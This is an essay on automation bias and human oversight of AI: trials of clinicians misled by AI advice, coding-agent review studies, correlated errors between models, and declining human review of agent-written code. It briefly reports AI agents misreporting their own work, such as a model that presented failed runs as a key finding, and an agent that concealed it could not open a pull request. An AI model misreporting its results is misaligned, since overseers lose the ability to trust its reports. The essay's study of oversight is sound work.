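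The most direct test of wrong advice from a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

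Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the recommendations, although they were optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, some of the difference also reflects help that the group given flawed advice didn't receive.

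There is less evidence on errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers had found most of these cancers without AI, so the drop is hard to attribute to a lack of skill.

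An AI aid can also make people more certain without leading them to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

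### How people supervise coding agents

People who supervise an AI agent may see little of its work until it is finished, whereas a radiologist who rates an image with an AI's help at least looks at the image. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a coding agent, which writes and changes software. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, followed by an experiment with 36 programmers.

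Some interviewees deliberately checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well so far. One had examined the AI's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed reliable. Another knew they weren't checking and called this "more of a discipline problem" than one of awareness. Others had stopped checking without noticing. One said that when very busy, they might not realise they were accepting things mindlessly. Another noticed only after an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

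In the experiment, each programmer used the agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it failed a test, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed all the tests provided but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

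Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have found the defects.

Most of the people who missed a defect had made some effort to check. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The 43 misses break down as follows:

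| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Telling people to check more would have addressed only part of the problem, because they also needed to know what could go wrong with a refund. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The experiment therefore partly tested skill, which people can lack for reasons unrelated to how much they trust an agent.

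Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that looking longer would have been enough to catch it. After seeing their results for the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

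A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people experienced the second sequence, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. It fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err, but a single success may be enough to restore that confidence.

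The experiment used small tasks with planted defects, and participants knew that nothing depended on the code. One participant said they would check more if the stakes were higher. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of those in the refund task but 8% of those in the hardest task, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

### Why vigilance fades

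People who check AI answers find little when errors are rare. If a model makes one serious error in every 200 answers and an analyst spends ten minutes checking each answer, she will work for about 33 hours per serious error, and she may still miss it. Checking a reliable model is more varied than watching the displays in Bainbridge's account, but similarly uneventful.

A run of good answers also feels like stronger evidence than it is. If the analyst has checked 50 answers and found no errors, she can rule out an error rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, but one answer in 20 could still be wrong. This assumes she would have noticed any error. If her checks were as poorly aimed as many in the coding experiment, she has learned much less.

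Fluent writing may remove another warning that an answer is wrong. A colleague who is unsure will often hesitate or say that someone else would know better, while a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies in his review tested this directly.

Some longer explanations appear to mislead people no more than shorter ones do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw a diagnosis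 with little or no explanation. The figure was 63–80% for those who saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.

A ranked list resembles the way doctors normally reason, which may have made it more convincing. The step-by-step format also produced the highest overall accuracy, 12 percentage points above radiologists working alone. The comparison of wrong answers is rough, though, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and these were not all the same cases. Explanations might help mainly when readers know enough to find a faulty step, as specialists reading scans often do.

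Checking an AI's answer also takes up time that the AI was meant to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an AI as its output became harder to verify. This is a problem because people often ask for help when they can't easily work out the answer themselves.

When an AI agent asks for permission before each step, people may start approving its requests without reading them. A coding agent might ask to install a package, then to run a test, then to delete a temporary file. If it makes 60 such requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the programmer spends half an hour reading requests that are nearly all harmless. She can approve them unread in about a minute. After a few weeks she may click without taking in what the request says, and so approve deleting a file that isn't temporary.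 This is often called approval fatigue.

People in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews described approving commands without examining them, but the experiment did not measure this because the agent applied its changes without asking. This evidence therefore leaves uncertain how quickly approval becomes automatic and whether fewer requests would restore attention. In the meantime, organisations should be careful about treating approval records as proof of close human oversight, because a log with 60 approvals would look the same if the programmer had read none of the requests.

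### When deferring to AI makes sense

It can be reasonable to accept an answer without checking it. People do this with calculators and train timetables, and insisting on their own judgement can make results worse. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial would probably have scored higher if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Whether a reviewer improves on an AI depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *h* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils by overruling them. Accuracy after her review is then:

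a(1 − s) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which requires h/s > a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers, roughly the success rate in the coding experiment, improves on the AI only if she spoils no more than about 2% of right ones.

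The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study can be compared with this standard. The simulated AI was right on 28 of the 40 test images, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table above apply to those 40 images, the most experienced radiologists scored about 71% overall and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists therefore followed most of the bad suggestions and rejected enough of the good ones to do worse than copying. More suspicion alone would not have solved this, because they could not tell which suggestions to trust.

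Measuring accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 200 answers, a ten-minute check costs £10 and the analyst catches 40% of errors. On average she catches one error for every 500 checks, at a cost of £5,000. If she never changes a right answer to a wrong one, checking is worthwhile when a typical error costs more than £5,000. Checking every routine email would waste money. A school funding calculation, in which one error can amount to hundreds of millions of pounds, would justify a far more expensive check.

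To know whether it is rational to defer to the AI, she would need its error rate on the kind of question she is asking, with the information she has given it. High average accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model might answer nearly every general question about pupil numbers correctly and still mislead her about a low total if she never mentioned that her file lists the wrong councils. She would also need to know how well she can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Her confidence is a poor guide to this, as the coding experiment showed, but a test with planted errors could measure it.

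The consequences of an error are often just as hard for her to judge. Someone who checks carefully only when a task looks important could fail to check an internal step like the Department for Education's faulty calculation.

She would also have to know whether anyone else is relying on her to check. Suppose she accepts the model's figure because it is usually right, and her manager approves it because he believes she has checked it. Both have a sensible reason to trust the figure, but neither has checked it.

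## What a second, independent reader adds

Officials at the Department for Education ran their school funding calculation twice with the same inputs, so the second run could have exposed an arithmetic error but not a council missing from the inputs. A second check helps only with errors the first one misses, so its value depends on how good each checker is and how often they miss the same errors.

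### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose a colleague misses a share *a* of the errors in a piece of work and an AI model misses a share *b*. If their misses are independent, the AI is no more likely to miss an error because the colleague missed it, and both miss a share *ab*. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share is larger:

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent. The formula follows from scoring each checker 1 for every error missed and 0 for every error found. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss the error, so the average product is the share of errors that both miss. This average equals the product of the two separate averages, *ab*, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is *r* times the product of the two standard deviations,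 and a score that equals 1 with probability *a* has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)).

If the colleague misses 30% of errors and the AI misses 20%, the results for every 100 errors are:

| Who checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Colleague alone | 30 |
| AI alone | 20 |
| Both, r = 0 | 6 |
| Both, r = 0.2 | 10 |
| Both, r = 0.5 | 15 |
| Both, r = 0.76 | 20 |

The correlation can't go above about 0.76 in this example, because two checkers together can't miss more errors than the AI misses alone. At that maximum, the colleague finds no errors that the AI missed.

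An organisation that replaces this colleague with the AI lets through 20 errors instead of 30. If it used both and their misses were independent, it would let through only 6, so replacement prevents 10 errors where using both would prevent 24. If their misses had a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, using both would prevent only 15 errors, and replacement would achieve two-thirds of that. Replacement forgoes most of the gain from using both only if *r* is below about 0.2.

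The formula counts an error as caught if either checker finds it, which assumes that someone then corrects it. It also leaves out false alarms and the time the colleague spends checking.

Two reviewers who never communicate can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard. The colleague misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 5% and 35%. Their overall miss rates are 30% and 20%, and within each group their misses are independent. Yet they both miss 9 errors in 100, rather than the 6 expected if their misses were independent overall, because both are more likely to miss the hard errors.

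### When the colleague consults the same model

The analyst might check her work with a model, fix the 80 errors it finds, and then ask her colleague to review the work, which he does with the same model. If he worked without the model and his misses were independent of the model's, he would find 14 of the remaining 20 errors. But if he stops half of the time after seeing that the model flags nothing, he finds only 7, and 13 errors get through. If he always stops there, all 20 get through.

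His own results would still look better. If he checked the original work, he would miss 30 errors in 100 without the model but only 13 with it, because the model would find most of them for him. A manager who tested staff one at a time would rightly conclude that the model had made him a better checker. But he has become a worse second reader of work the model has already checked, because 13 errors now get through instead of 6.

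Researchers call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker but cause correlated failures. The overall outcome can then be worse than if each had used noisier, independent judgement.

Two people can use the same model and still make different checks. The colleague might attach the forecast file, or ask about boundary changes because he remembers the last merger. His knowledge then affects what the model looks at, so the model may find something it missed when the analyst asked.

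### Whether models make different mistakes

Asking one model twice adds little if it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested AI agents that answered forecasting questions. The errors of two agents running separately on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

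If the same correlation applied to checking, two runs of a model that misses 20% of errors would both miss about 15 in 100, compared with 4 if the runs were independent. Replacing the second run with a colleague who misses 30% would work about as well if the colleague's misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, and better if the correlation were lower. A less accurate second reader can therefore be more useful than an equally accurate copy of the first. These figures are only an illustration, because the correlation comes from forecasting, which is a different task from finding errors.

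Organisations could instead use a model from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

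Unlike *r*, this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. It matters most when someone compares two answers. If the analyst asks two models about her pupil total and they give different wrong explanations, she can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, but if they give the same wrong explanation, she will probably feel more confident in it. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong options that would also fool people.

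*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how much the models share faults in reasoning. If two forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they have the same error, even if 20% was a sensible estimate. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar architecture may explain the correlation.

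Any estimate of how much a second reader adds depends on what counts as independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more often than chance would predict just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This makes it harder to say why models fail together, but if an organisation relies on both, the errors they share get through whatever the reason.

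*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of companies or model families is a weak guide to how independent a set of models is, and that an audit should compare how the models behave. An organisation could do this by planting errors and comparing which ones its models and staff miss. If a colleague misses 30 out of 100 planted errors, the AI misses 20, and 12 of the errors are missed by both, the correlation between their misses is about 0.33. A second model can still be worthwhile. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research which found that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about individual cases.

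### Models that review their own work

A model that reviews its own answer is likely to accept a mistake if it would make the same mistake again. Kim and colleagues tested this by having models mark other models' answers. The marking models overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This effect was larger when both models came from the same developer. The marking models also understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

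Shared mistakes can produce this pattern without any favouritism. Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own output relative to other work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models showed no less self-preference and sometimes more. Buying a better model may therefore reduce errors without making its review of its own work more impartial.

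The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on work that its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), so their work still needed someone to check and correct it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of the tests that a second reader might have caught. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who had not set up the experiment might have asked why so many answers were blank. Another model might also have flagged the blanks, especially if it saw the settings and results but not the first model's interpretation.

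### Whether two people catch more than one

The argument so far has assumed that a second person checks as carefully as they would alone. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), an aviation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, compared two-person crews with people supervising automation alone. Crews were just as likely to miss an event that the automated aid had not flagged, and just as likely to follow its advice when other information contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow contradicted advice, but they still missed events that the aid had not flagged.

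This result is much worse than independence would predict. If each person independently missed half of the unflagged events, a crew would miss only a quarter. Both crew members may have relied on the same aid, much as two office workers might rely on the same model, or each may have expected the other to be watching. An experiment can fail to detect a modest benefit, so the result does not prove that a second person adds nothing. The crew members were also more like a reviewer who has watched the same screen all afternoon than a colleague who comes to a file fresh from another project.

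Expecting someone else to do the checking is a form of diffusion of responsibility, in which people make less effort because others share the task. Suppose two people each miss 30% of errors when working alone. If their misses are independent, 9 errors in 100 get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and their individual miss rates rise to 55%, about 30 get through, the same number that one person working alone would miss. If their miss rates rose only to 40%, 16 would get through, so the second reader would still add some benefit.

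There is less evidence on how much people relax. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for automation-related errors, and tried to make some of them feel more accountable. This had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may be that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. The study gives limited support to the idea that a named reviewer will check better, because better performance was linked to the pilots' own sense of responsibility rather than to the researchers' attempt to create it.

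Pilots in the same study also tended to falsely remember seeing cues they expected. An honest reviewer may therefore give a misleading answer when asked afterwards what she checked.

### One person with AI compared with two people

The best-known comparison of AI with a human teammate took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) asked 791 employees to develop product ideas for their own business units during one-day workshops in 2024. They randomly assigned the employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had written them.

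| Who worked on the proposal | Increase in quality over one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to the AI made almost no difference to average quality. Pairs with AI seemed more likely to produce an exceptional proposal. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8% for individuals with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

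These results are weak evidence of how many errors a colleague catches. The experts rated each proposal as a whole and its novelty and feasibility, but their ratings don't measure how many mistakes participants made or corrected. A strong idea can raise the rating of a proposal that contains a false figure. The same experts might have rated the Department for Education's funding calculation highly, since its total was only 0.62% too low. AI also made the proposals much longer, which leaves more for a reviewer to check. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and about 890 with it.

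One part of the experiment comes closer to testing judgement. Participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have approved participants' ideas too readily, whereas a human teammate is more likely to object. People may also judge an idea less well when they haven't fully worked it out themselves. Individuals without AI also seemed better at choosing than participants with it, so having a human partner can't explain the whole difference. Some participants may not have used the AI at this stage. The result justifies investigating whether AI weakens people's judgement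 of their own work, but it does not establish that a colleague would have caught more errors.

AI also led people from different departments to propose more similar ideas. Without it, research staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as a benefit, because each person could do work that used to need someone from the other department. But departments are useful checks on each other partly because they notice different things. If both develop their views with the same model, a second reader from the other department may add less than before. The experiment didn't test whether the two groups also began to miss the same errors.

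### Combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a widely cited review that combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This seems to contradict the idea that a person and an AI do better together. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more likely to succeed when people outperformed the AI and when the task was to create content.

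Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their review is now largely out of date as a guide to what AI systems can do. The reason human-AI combinations can fail is less dated. The joint-miss formula assumes that an error is caught whenever either checker finds it. But a person who sees the AI's answer before making the final decision can overrule right answers as well as wrong ones, which is how the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study apparently did worse than the AI alone.

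More recent research on medical diagnosis avoided much of this problem by combining the answers differently. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* merged 40,762 physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases with the diagnoses of five language models. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, or groups made up of only one or the other. The result held across medical specialties and levels of experience. According to the Max Planck Society, people and models made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out.

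This is good evidence that a person can add something even to several strong models, and it fits the finding that models often share each other's mistakes. It most clearly supports having a second human reader who forms a view before seeing the model's answer. If the physicians had started from the models' lists, their errors would probably have been more like the models' errors.

Combining answers was also easier in the study than it is in an office. Every physician and model answered the same question about the same written case, and a fixed method merged their lists. The analyst and her colleague would have to settle a disagreement with the model themselves, and might settle it wrongly. They would also have to agree on what the question was. Merging answers about why pupil numbers are falling would not help if the real problem is that the file lists the wrong councils.

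## What has happened to human code review

In most office work, colleagues' checking of each other leaves little trace, but programmers do much of theirs in writing. They propose changes to shared software as pull requests, and the website that hosts the software records who commented on each one, what they said, who approved it and how long it took. Researchers can therefore measure how human review changed as some AI agents began to write code and others began to review it.

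### An ordinary review

Suppose a programmer at the ministry changes the funding code so that it looks for two new councils instead of Cumbria. She opens a pull request, which shows the lines she removed and added. In it, she explains what she changed and why. Automated tests run on the new code. A colleague reads the changed lines and comments on some of them. He might suggest a clearer name for a variable, or ask whether the forecast file lists the new councils yet. She answers and revises her code, and he approves it. Someone then merges the change into the shared software.

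Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, studied this process at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 employees who reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most popular reason for review, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, most of them small errors of logic. Another 29% were suggestions for improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making the code easier to read. Questions about what a change was for, and explanations of it, were the second most common kind of comment.

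Review also spread knowledge. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning as a reason for it, and they said that authors learn from the comments while reviewers learn how another part of the software works. One manager used review to prepare other people as backups for code that only one or two experts understood. A programmer copied in his whole team so that everyone would know about his change before he made it. The comments show little of this learning, because only 12 of the 570 pointed the author to something to read, and a reviewer who learns from a colleague's code may write nothing.

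Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different, mostly deeper feedback. Reviewers talked to the code's author in person 20–40% of the time. AI could make changes harder to understand, because a programmer who submits an agent's code may not know why the agent wrote it that way, and colleagues who write less code themselves may know fewer files well.

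These findings come from one company, but later research is consistent with them. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) describes two surveys, one at Microsoft and one of open-source projects, in which removing functional defects ranked only third among the reasons for review.

### How often people review agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for popular projects on GitHub. They counted who had left review comments on each one:

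| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in reviewing 5,350 of these changes, or 16%. The other 84% had no recorded review or only review by agents.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing both kinds of changes at almost the same rate: 30.1% of 9,616 agent-written changes and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones. The 84% figure is so high mainly because of the remaining projects, where people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' changes. There is no sample of human-written changes from those projects, so people there may review all code lightly, not just code written by agents.

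People did comment differently depending on whether an agent or a human wrote the change. About 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A person might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at a red warning.

A missing review record also doesn't mean that nobody read the change. A project maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues counted even a formal approval as no review if it had no comment.

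*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which also covers public projects, found that agents' pull requests skipped review more often than people's, but the gap was narrowing. Projects seemed to decide which changes to review by how risky they looked. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was 8–14% across all types. Leaving tests unreviewed may be a mistake, though an understandable one, since a faulty test doesn't break the product. A test that an agent has weakened can let through errors in everything that programmers later check with it.

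### What people and agents say in reviews

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each about one block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. People started 123,393 of the conversations, and AI agents that comment on proposed changes started the rest.

Review conversations that people started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, at just under 2 comments compared with 1.76. It isn't clear that the increase reflects closer checking, because the agents' own replies count towards the total. In one conversation of 16 turns, an agent offered to open a separate pull request but didn't say that it couldn't until the reviewer asked where the pull request was. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests tended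 to draw more comments and that projects merged them faster, but the differences were negligible.

Conversations that an AI reviewer started were much shorter than those a person started, and 85–87% of them ended after the AI's first comment. Some code authors fixed the code without replying, and others presumably ignored the comment. Zhong and colleagues found that about a quarter of AI reviewers' opening comments on human-written code led directly to a related change, compared with almost half of human reviewers' comments.

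The comments also differed in content. Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author was removing something. That share fell to 17% when they reviewed an agent's code. Asking why can expose a misunderstanding that no single line of code reveals, as the question about the forecast file would have done, so this drop may matter more than the length of the conversations.

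Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at what happened to agent-written pull requests after review. From 3,109 with review comments, their main comparison used those with no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes. Projects merged 127 of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had commented on (68.4%). The rate was 61–68% where both AI and people had commented.

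This could mean that human review rescues changes that would otherwise fail. It could equally mean that people don't comment on changes they never intend to merge. A high merge rate also isn't always good, since a project that merges everything will merge the defects too. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that unhelpful comments from AI reviewers contributed to the lower merge rate. They searched the comments on the 98 rejected changes for words that suggest an important problem. For 60% of those changes, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words. But they did not search the comments on merged changes this way, and those may have been just as unhelpful.

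### The arithmetic of review load

Open-source maintainers can leave a stranger's pull request unread for months, but a company usually wants to use the code its staff write, so more code means more reviewing.

If a team produces *N* changes a week, a careful review takes *t* hours and *R* people share the work equally, each reviewer needs *Nt/R* hours a week. With 50 changes, half an hour per review and ten reviewers, each needs two and a half hours. If AI doubles the number of changes, each needs five. Reviewers who still spend only two and a half hours can review half the changes carefully and let the rest through unreviewed, or spend half as long on each change. If every change has to wait for a careful review, the queue grows by 50 changes a week, and after a month it holds four weeks' work. Larger changes add to the problem because they take longer to review.

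*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, and asked them to use AI to do it. They reached the target in ten months. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

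The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

Percentages hide part of what happened, because the total was growing. Converted to rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, they look like this:

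| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that received reviewer comments rose roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals doubled. Most of the additional code therefore got a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but people who approved twice as many changes, many of them larger, are unlikely to have given each one as much attention as before.

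When people did engage with AI-written code, they don't seem to have treated it more lightly than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The AI label wasn't assigned at random, so some of the difference may reflect harder tasks.

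Careful review also stayed slow. Among merged changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from the first saved version of the code to merging. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across the whole company fell in 2026, but mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review. The share of pull requests that AI reviewers commented on rose from 19% to 84%, and the company began approving some pull requests automatically.

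The company could have asked engineers to use some of the time AI saved them to read each other's code. But its target counted merged changes, so an extra hour on a colleague's pull request added nothing to an engineer's own total.

He and colleagues describe the company as unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. They treat its gains in output as an upper limit. Companies whose output grows less should have less trouble reviewing it.

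### Whether more defects escape

At this company, fewer people checked each change, but the available measures of quality barely moved. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, often because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after He and colleagues adjusted for how busy each programmer was. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

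The revert data are weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Counting reverts misses defects that nobody has noticed and defects that programmers fix by writing more code. The data also don't cover incidents, in which software fails while customers are using it, and they end in the month when output was highest, so slow-acting defects in the newest code had no time to appear.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports much worse results. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median review took five times as long, and teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review. Bugs per pull request rose by 29%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled.

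The tripling of incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with Faros's other figures. Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by 58%. For both to be true, teams would have had to merge only about half as many pull requests as before, yet Faros found that each developer merged 16% more. The numbers probably come from different groups of companies. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed as teams adopted it, and Faros sells monitoring tools, so it has a reason to stress what can go wrong.

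The rise in bugs per pull request is more believable, partly because pull requests also became 51% larger. If larger changes contain more bugs, code quality per line may not have fallen. Both sources could be right, since a defect can cause an incident without leading to a revert. Even together, they don't establish how many more defects reach customers when people review less.

### Whether reviewers ask more of AI-written code

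Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they trusted AI-written changes less at first, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts about a change, 19% would block it when a human had written it and 44% when AI had.

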